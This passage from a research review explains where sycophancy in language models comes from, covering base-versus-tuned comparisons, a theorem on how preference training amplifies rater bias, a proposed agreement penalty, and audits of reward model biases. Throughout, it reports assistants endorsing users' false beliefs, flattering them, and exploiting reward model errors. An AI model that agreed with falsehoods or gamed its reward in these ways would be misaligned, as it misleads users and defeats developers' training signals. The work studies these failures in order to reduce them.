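The post reports the same test on OpenAI's models, using the questions about language research. A model with no bias towards the user's view would agree with it 50% of the time. The base model davinci averaged 53.7% and the newer davinci-002 averaged 53.5%, and agreement did not rise with model size. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic. Another tuned model, text-davinci-001, was much less so, although OpenAI had tuned it by the same method as text-davinci-002,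 so the tuning data seem to have mattered as well as the method.

Commenters tried to explain the conflict with Anthropic's result. One of the Anthropic paper's authors suggested that the two tests had summarised the models' probabilities differently, but recalculating barely changed the results. Another commenter noticed that the prompts ended differently. Matching the ending moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, still far from a strong preference. A third wondered whether Anthropic's "base" models had received some assistant training, which Ethan Perez had denied when nostalgebraist asked.

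Perhaps the most useful comment was that a base model's sycophancy must depend heavily on the prompt. People agree with each other on some websites and argue on others, and a base model has learned to continue both kinds of conversation. There may also be real differences between companies' models, since Google researchers found sycophancy in their larger PaLM base models too.

### Comparing models stage by stage

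Researchers have also measured sycophancy using different definitions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five, and noted that current research doesn't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly resolve the dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions came from successive stages of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and final release. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

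Each model answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes after a line such as "I think the answer is B". Counting changed answers mixes up how strongly the claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measured both. A model's lead is

$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

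Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggested answer 20%. Its own answer leads by 1.1, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the user's claim shifts this lead by 1.5 toward the suggested answer, the model switches. If further training changes the probabilities to 80% and 10%, the lead becomes 2.1, and the model keeps its answer after the same shift. It looks less sycophantic, even though the user's claim shifts the lead as much as before.

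Something similar happened in the real models. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so the tuned models changed fewer answers in this test even though the claims still influenced them. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) found much the same in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, comparing base and tuned models from six families.

The base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind for each pair of base and released models on each of four datasets, and both models gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Not all of a claim's effect is deference, because merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of a professor's claim.

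The results differed when users objected after the model had answered. When a user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the team could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released, tuned models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. If the user suggested another answer instead, they switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions. The same sentence placed before the question had changed their answers on only 12% to 52% of questions.

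This helps to explain why Perez and colleagues found little effect from RLHF while studies of conversations find a large effect from training. Base models can defer to an opinion in the prompt and still keep their own answers when a user objects. Models start giving way to objections later, but before preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised version gave way most often, and preference training reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, both supervised training and preference training increased it.

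Not all results agree. Yao and colleagues cite work in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that base models are generally swayed much less than tuned ones by misleading cues, including casual hints in the prompt. Yao and colleagues' own tests cover only multiple-choice answers and a single follow-up message.

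Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The vectors they studied formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. This is evidence that a base model represents these traits early, but not that it acts on them, because a model needs some representation of flattery just to predict what a flatterer will write.

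### Preference training without biased raters

In the same OLMo 3 family, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy emerged at the preference stage. This doesn't necessarily mean that human ratings caused it, because preference training can be done without them. The OLMo 3 data include pairs made by "delta learning", which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so nobody has to judge which answer is better.

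The team traced the sycophancy to the model that supplied the preferred answers. Six other methods that also learn from contrasting pairs each produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, though the same filtering worked well against other unwanted behaviours. Choosing especially sycophantic examples from the delta-learning data didn't make the trained model meaningfully more sycophantic, but the same selection from an ordinary preference dataset did.

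A rise in sycophancy after preference training is therefore weak evidence that human raters caused it if the source of the preferences is unknown. In this case, the model seems to have learned sycophancy from another model.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Biases other than sycophancy may have a different origin. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 biases that psychologists have studied in people, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that developers had used to tune them, and fine-tuned each model on each dataset. They repeated every combination three times to allow for chance.

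Models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the biases came from the instruction data. The researchers grouped the results both ways and scored how well each grouping fit, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, and grouping by instruction dataset scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal, but only the grouping by pretrained model was clearly better than chance on this measure. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

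At least one of the biases was barely visible before tuning. Both base models scored close to zero on the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, where a positive score means a bias in the usual human direction. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the models still moved in their original directions. Pretraining seems to have determined how the models would respond to tuning, even though the bias appeared only after tuning.

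Itzhak and colleagues showed that a model can still inherit much of its behavior from the base policy after later training. The main limitation for the argument about ratings is that they swapped supervised examples and didn't use preference training, so their experiment can't show whether ratings would have changed that behavior.

### A preference for inaction and for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gives more reason to think the bias comes from training after pretraining. The study gave moral dilemmas to people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. People often judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. The chatbots showed this bias more strongly than the people did.

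Most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse if someone rephrased the question. For example, a chatbot gives opposite advice if it answers "no" both to a user who asks whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and to one who asks whether to stay. On dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between such wordings, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The four chatbots' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

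To find the source of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The pretrained version showed neither bias, while the chat version showed both strongly. Centaur, a version further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, also showed neither. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce the biases, but something about tuning a model to be a chatbot produced or greatly enlarged them.

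But the chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The people in the study also weren't Llama's raters. If ratings caused the lean towards "no", raters didn't simply pass on their own habit, since people showed little of it. They may have liked cautious advice in each conversation without seeing that it was inconsistent across conversations. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, that collecting people's judgements of answers isn't enough to detect such biases, and that developers should test for inconsistency directly.

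### How much of the blame falls on ratings

How much of the bias comes from ratings depends on the behaviour. The tendency to treat a claim in the prompt as evidence seems to come mostly from pretraining. Giving way to an objection that gives no reasons comes mostly from later training, but supervised examples alone can be enough to produce it. The evidence that ratings contribute to bias is strongest for flattering feedback, which increased in all three of Anthropic's optimisation experiments.

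Ratings may also influence the supervised stage. ShareGPT, a dataset used to train some of the models in Itzhak and colleagues' replication, consists of conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. A model that imitates those conversations can pick up raters' preferences even if nobody rates its answers.

Sycophancy that remains after training is also partly due to the ratings. In the earlier example, the assistant endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its answers before training. If raters chose the correction 60% of the time, the same formula, with $\beta$ at 0.1, predicts that training would reduce this to less than 1%. Real training falls short of that prediction, and reward models generalise imperfectly. Still, when sycophancy survives a lot of optimisation, the reward model probably wasn't penalising it consistently.

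In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to defend misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers for each, and had different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth, choosing from the same answers, still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because the model had produced nothing better. By this rough measure, two-thirds of the failures were due to the reward model and one-third to the model that wrote the answers.

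That split comes from an artificial case in which the model was told to deceive and the reward model was trained partly on AI judgements. It also measures how much sycophancy a better judge could have removed, not how much the ratings created. A cleaner test would use the same base policy and supervised examples throughout and vary only the raters, but none of these studies did that. On the evidence so far, ratings are one of several causes of sycophancy, and they probably do more to help it survive training than to create it.

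## A theorem on when training amplifies rater bias

When Anthropic's researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of many answers, the model's feedback became more flattering, but its answers agreed less often with users' wrong suggestions. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shapira and colleagues derived a condition that predicts whether a behaviour will increase or decrease, based on how the reward model scores the answers the base policy already gives.

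In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. The researchers count every answer as either agreeing with this false belief or correcting it.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. Assume for simplicity that the reward model gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing score is then 0.405 higher.

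### How far training moves the assistant

The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best-scoring assistant. Shapira and colleagues write it with the optimisation pressure, $k = 1/\beta$, multiplying the reward:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\rho$ is again the base policy, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A drift cost of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10.

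In the example, each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{0.405}$, or 1.5. The base policy agrees 30% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 7. A pressure of 1 raises the odds to 4.5 to 7, or 39%. A pressure of 5 multiplies the original odds by about 7.6, and a pressure of 10 by about 58. The table gives the resulting rates of agreement, along with two variations on the example.

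| Pressure | Base policy agrees 30%, raters favour agreement 60–40 | Base policy agrees 30%, raters favour correction 60–40 | Base policy agrees 1%, raters favour agreement 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% | 37% |

The assistant reaches the raters' 60% at a pressure of about 3.1. Above that pressure, training has amplified the raters' bias as well as the base policy's.

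Training can also amplify a preference for the truth. If raters pick the correction 60% of the time, a pressure of 5 cuts the assistant's rate of agreement from 30% to about 5%. Raters who choose correctly only slightly more often than chance can therefore produce an assistant that is nearly always right.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that training with the drift penalty doesn't reproduce the raters' split, even when the reward model has captured it exactly, because the result depends partly on what the base policy preferred.

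Their alternative replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the trained model reproduces the raters' split. In tests on two language models, it reduced a measure of the mismatch by 29% and 41%. If the example had only one answer of each kind, this method would put agreement at 60%, whatever the base policy's starting rate. That seems right for matters of taste, where a 40% minority deserves some answers it likes, but for a false belief it still doubles the base policy's rate of error.

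### The condition for amplification

Real answers of the same kind don't all score alike, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and let $p_0$ and $p_k$ be the probabilities of agreement before and after training. Their Theorem 1 is

$$p_k - p_0 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\rho\!\left(A,\; e^{k r}\right)}{Z}$$

Training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative. The covariance is positive when the base policy's agreeing answers tend to have higher values of $e^{kr}$ than its correcting ones. The proof doesn't use any property specific to agreement, so $A$ could instead mark answers that contain a bulleted list.

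We can check this on the example. With the correcting score set to 0 and the agreeing score set to 0.405, $e^{kr}$ at pressure 5 is 1 for corrections and 7.59 for agreement, so $Z$ is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 7.59$, or 2.98. The covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (7.59 - 1)$, or 1.38. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives a rise of about 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%, as in the table.

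At weak pressure the condition becomes simpler, because $e^{kr}$ is then close to $1 + kr$ and only average scores matter. Agreement rises if the base policy's agreeing answers score higher on average than its correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, $\Delta$. For a small pressure,

$$p_k - p_0 \approx k\, p_0 (1 - p_0)\, \Delta$$

In the example this predicts a rise of 8.5 points at pressure 1, and the exact figure is 9.1.

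Weak pressure barely moves a base policy that already strongly favors one answer, because the factor $p_0(1 - p_0)$ is largest when the policy is evenly split and shrinks towards zero at either end. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, pressure 1 adds half a percentage point. Stronger pressure still moves it, and at pressure 10 the same policy agrees 37% of the time, as the last column of the table shows. Weak pressure also does little to remove an existing bias. An assistant that agrees 99% of the time still agrees 98.5% of the time after pressure 1 from raters who prefer the correction, which is one way sycophancy can survive training that opposes it.

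The effect of strong pressure is harder to predict, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few highest scores. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which this weighting reverses the direction of drift. To illustrate, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 but one in twenty is excellent and scores 3. Corrections average 0.15, so weak pressure favours agreement, which rises from 30% of answers to 37% at pressure 1. At pressure 3 it falls to 2%, because nearly all the assistant's answers are now excellent corrections.

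Conversely, on some prompts corrections may score better on average while a few very persuasive agreeing answers score best of all. Averaging over ordinary answers would make such a prompt look safe.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-N. Let $U(y)$ be the chance that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher than $y$. An answer wins only if it beats all $N-1$ others, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$, and the change in agreement is

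$$p_N - p_0 = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_\rho\!\left(A,\; U^{\,N-1}\right)$$

The proof assumes that no two answers tie. The worked example has many ties, but it can be solved directly. Since agreeing answers score higher, best-of-4 picks an agreeing answer unless all four answers are corrections. The chance of four corrections is $0.7^4$, or 24%, so it picks an agreeing answer 76% of the time.

The size of the bias doesn't affect this result, because best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer regardless of the margin. If raters had preferred agreement by 51% to 49%, and the reward model had learned that exactly, best-of-4 would still produce agreement 76% of the time. Training with a drift penalty amplifies small biases less. At pressure 5, the 51–49 split would raise agreement only to 34%.

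### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from the ratings, and Theorems 4 and 5 of the paper connect the two. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. Take the chance that raters pick the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, convert it into log-odds, and average over the pairs that the base policy would produce:

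$$B = \mathrm{E}\!\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

By Theorem 4, the mean reward gap equals $B$ when raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the sign of $B$ determines whether sycophancy grows under weak optimization pressure. If raters choose the sycophantic response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405.

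$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs, because log-odds give a lot of weight to near-certain outcomes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are ordinary and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the fawning answers have log-odds of −4.6, which pulls the average down to about −0.09, so weak pressure reduces sycophancy.

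In the case just described, this exception holds only at low pressure. Agreement falls slightly at first, but it is back above its original 30% once the pressure exceeds about 0.1. Training soon removes the fawning answers, and the ordinary agreeing ones, which raters like, become more common. By pressure 5, agreement has reached 75%, almost the same as if the fawning answers had never existed. Rare, strong rejections can determine the initial direction of training, but they don't stop agreement from rising under prolonged optimisation.

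Real raters may also make choices that no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing and two correcting answers. Raters choose one of the agreeing answers over the first correction 98% of the time, the first correction over the second 94% of the time, and the second correction over that same agreeing answer 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which a single score per answer can't represent. In the full example, the rater bias $B$ is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a reward gap of −0.07, which has the opposite sign.

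Theorem 5 limits how much damage a poor fit can do. If every choice probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$\Delta \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

For probabilities between 10% and 90%, the gap in the worked example is certain to stay positive if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. This requirement is quite strict, but it assumes the worst case.

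The proofs idealise both stages of training by assuming that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can give any answer any score, and that the assistant then reaches the exact optimum. A real reward model learns from limited data and generalises across prompts, so it may reward agreement on one topic because agreement was right on another. A real assistant can also exploit errors in the reward model that did not come from the raters, which is known as overoptimisation. The theorem isolates one mechanism, and other effects could strengthen or hide it.

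### How biased real raters are

Sharma and colleagues estimated the six-point effect for equally truthful answers, but the theorem depends on the total preference in mixed pairs, where the correction has the advantage of being true.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, come closer to measuring that total. The Meta team used an AI grader to judge whether answers in three sets of human comparisons agreed with users inappropriately, for example by endorsing a false claim. In most pairs, the grader gave both answers the same verdict. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, their counts imply that raters chose it about 58% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, about 55% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and about 50% in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

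The example's 60% is therefore a little high but not absurd. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, pressure 5 would raise that rate to about 68% with the HH-RLHF figure and about 55% with Chatbot Arena's, and would hardly change it with Community Alignment's.

These are averages over very different prompts, while the theorem applies to each prompt separately. On false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2 points. Chatbot Arena voters also leaned slightly against agreement when the user made a false claim but seemed open to correction.

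Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like an answer that seems supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and think the agreeing answer is right. If shared false beliefs matter much, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since a stranger is less likely to share the mistake. They conjecture this but don't test it.

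The dataset comparison is compatible with the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that Community Alignment's annotators started with prompts the researchers supplied and then wrote their own. But the two groups also differed in nationality, instructions and subject matter, any of which could explain the gap. A proper test would have both prompt writers and strangers rate the same answers, and it wouldn't be expensive.

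### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Anthropic's study to measure how often reward models favour agreement. They included both the tentative suggestions and the "Are you sure?" challenges.

The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt. They instructed the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which were trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

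The reward models gave truthful answers the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The researchers didn't control for length or tone, and a model told to support the user probably writes more warmly than one told to correct mistakes, so some of the measured gap may be a preference for warmth. Some prompts also don't involve a false belief. In about a fifth of those listed, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is correct. In one prompt, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

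The researchers next separated the prompts where the reward model scored agreeing answers higher from the rest. They then applied best-of-N to each group, using a different model to write the answers. As N grew, agreement increased in the first group and decreased in the second.

This result is partly expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. Still, it shows that scores for answers written to specific instructions also predict what happens to answers a model gives without those instructions. It also suggests that rare high scores, which could in theory reverse the direction, usually don't.

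For reinforcement learning, Shapira and colleagues make only one comparison, between a public model based on Llama 3 and a version trained further with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. That fits the theory, but they don't report how the reward used in that training scored agreement, so the comparison can't establish that a reward gap caused the rise.

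Overall sycophancy can rise even when raters favour correction on most prompts. In the worked example, raters favour agreement 60–40 on 35% of prompts and correction 60–40 on the rest, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time on all of them. At pressure 5, agreement rises to 76% on the smaller group and falls to 5% on the larger one, which leaves the overall rate at 30%. At pressure 10, the overall rate is 34%. It can rise because agreement starts at 30%, so it has up to 70 points to gain on the smaller group and at most 30 to lose on the larger one.

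Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether reinforcement learning moves a model toward a bias in the reward, though they used AI judges instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the value and another copy with a judge that rewarded its opposite.

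After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judges rewarded the value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the models whose judges rewarded the opposite and 37.9% for those with a neutral judge. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and grew during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to about 3 points at the end. When the researchers picked values at random, the differences went in both directions. The direction is consistent with the theorem, but the change is far smaller than the jump from 30% to 76% in the worked example. Real training runs may put much less effective pressure on this behaviour than the formula assumes, and the judges were also scoring many other things.

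### A penalty for agreeing

If a reward gap drives the increase, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty $\lambda$ on agreeing answers to prompts that contain a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the base policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.405 at any pressure. Subtracting it makes the two kinds of answer score the same, and agreement returns to 30%. On prompts where training would reduce sycophancy anyway, the penalty is zero.

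The penalty provably yields the assistant closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all assistants that are no more sycophantic than the base policy. It shifts probability from agreeing answers to correcting ones but doesn't change the preferences within each kind, so a clear correction is still favored over a muddled one by as much as before. It also doesn't remove the base policy's own sycophancy. If the base policy endorsed a falsehood 30% of the time, the corrected assistant does too.

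Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This only guarantees that average agreement doesn't rise. For example, a base policy might agree 30% of the time on each of two equally common prompts, with raters favouring agreement 60–40 on the first and correction 60–40 on the second. At pressure 5, a single penalty of about 0.17 keeps average agreement at 30%, but agreement is 58% on the first prompt and 2% on the second, so the penalty hardly helps users who ask the first question.

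Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. An AI judge or a small classifier could do this, but people often imply agreement through what they emphasise or leave out. Training would also reward the assistant for any kind of agreement the detector misses. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, since otherwise it would teach the assistant to contradict people who are right. A developer therefore has to know which beliefs are false, at least for the training prompts.

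Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment with a similar one, in Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward and used the result to choose among up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems.

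They measured sycophancy by how much warmer the comments were when the user said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. Choosing from more comments widened this difference with the ordinary reward and narrowed it with the penalty.

The experiment shows that a detector can be good enough to reverse the effect of mild selection. It doesn't test the claim that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves the other benefits of training, because Papadatos and Freedman chose the strength of their penalty by a rule of thumb. They also used only best-of-N, and reinforcement learning would give the assistant many more chances to find flattery that the probe doesn't detect.

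## Length, formatting and confidence: audits of reward models

Shapira and colleagues' theorem implies that training should also make confident wording or bulleted lists more common if the reward model overrates them. Researchers audit reward models for such biases by having them score answers chosen to expose a particular preference.

An audit of the reward model alone doesn't show where a bias came from. If raters have the bias, developers need better ratings. If only the reward model has it, perhaps because it rewards a feature that tends to appear in answers raters like, the ratings may be fine, and developers need to change what the model learns from them. Few studies compare people's ratings with the reward model's scores on the same answers, which is necessary to tell the two cases apart.

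### Confident wording hides errors from raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied the raters themselves. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

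The error marks weren't fully reliable either. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the swap hadn't affected their accuracy. They probably formed a low opinion of the whole answer and then found fault with its parts.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. They collected ratings of 1,500 texts and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

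Assertiveness also correlated with the overall score, at 0.68. This alone proves little, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. The missed errors are stronger evidence, although they depend on Hosking and colleagues' own checking, which they admit wasn't strictly unbiased.

This shows the bias in raters, but the evidence that it carries over to assistants is weaker. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 chat model, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that had learned from preference scores in a different way. The researchers call this result preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

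### The same answers shown to people and to reward models

The best evidence that reward models acquire biases of their own comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The study used counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both versions, any quirks it introduced were less likely to affect the comparison.

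The team tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the team compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, because they favoured the jargon-heavy or vaguer version much more often than people did. They disagreed only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked the lists too. On sycophancy, the models chose the flattering version about as often as people did.

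The training data suggest how a reward model might come to like jargon when people don't. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, the rater had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Knowledgeable answers probably contain more technical terms, so raters who wanted knowledge ended up choosing jargon slightly more often than not. A reward model can't tell from those choices which of the two they wanted. Once the rewriting had separated the jargon from the knowledge, people no longer preferred it and the reward models still did. (The people who judged the pairs weren't the ones who had labelled the training data, so some of the difference could lie between the two groups.)

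Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this kind of bias fairly directly, by adding counterfactual pairs to the training data with the exaggerated version marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. The same method could worsen the confidence bias that Hosking and colleagues found. If ordinary raters labelled pairs that differed in assertiveness, many would presumably pick the more assertive version, and the extra data would strengthen the bias.

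### Five reward models tested for known biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a broader audit without human judges. They tested five public reward models. Four were recent, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how well reward models pick the better answer. The fifth, built on the language model DeBERTa, is older and weaker. The table gives the main results.

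| Reward model | Picks the right solution, normal length | Picks the right solution, padded | Accuracy lost if the right answer is hedged | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

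For the length test, each reward model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The two were similar in length, averaging 171 and 184 words. A language model then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. Padding makes a solution worse, but a padded correct solution should still score higher than an incorrect one.

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance unless the correct solution was longer, which is the traditional length bias. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. In a sample from Chatbot Arena, human voters tended to favor longer answers, with winning answers averaging 192 words and losing ones 160. The newer models' penalty on length therefore probably comes from the attempt to remove the original bias,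 and it has only been demonstrated in reward models.

Hedging had a larger effect than padding on three of the four newer models. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The model seems to have learned to favour confident wording from human raters, possibly more strongly than they do, but the audit can't confirm this because it didn't have people judge the same answers.

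The last column covers only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so ignorance doesn't excuse the agreement.

The audit also found two less familiar biases. Reward models scored the correct option differently depending on its place in a list. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the others tended to favour the first. Scores also varied with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance by calculating how much more probable the text was under one language model than under a panel of others. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model with this bias could favour an assistant for sounding like the models that wrote its training data. The study demonstrates both biases only in reward models.

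### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

Audits like these find only the biases that researchers thought to test for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose candidate biases instead.

The search begins with answers to prompts on one topic and the scores a reward model gave them. A language model looks for features that are more common in the high-scoring answers. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores both versions. A feature $A$ counts as a bias if

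$$\mathrm{E}\left[r(x, y_{A}) - r(x, y_{\text{not }A})\right] > 0$$

and a separate judge prefers the version without it more often than not. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for people. The most promising candidates survive to the next round, where a language model proposes variations on them.

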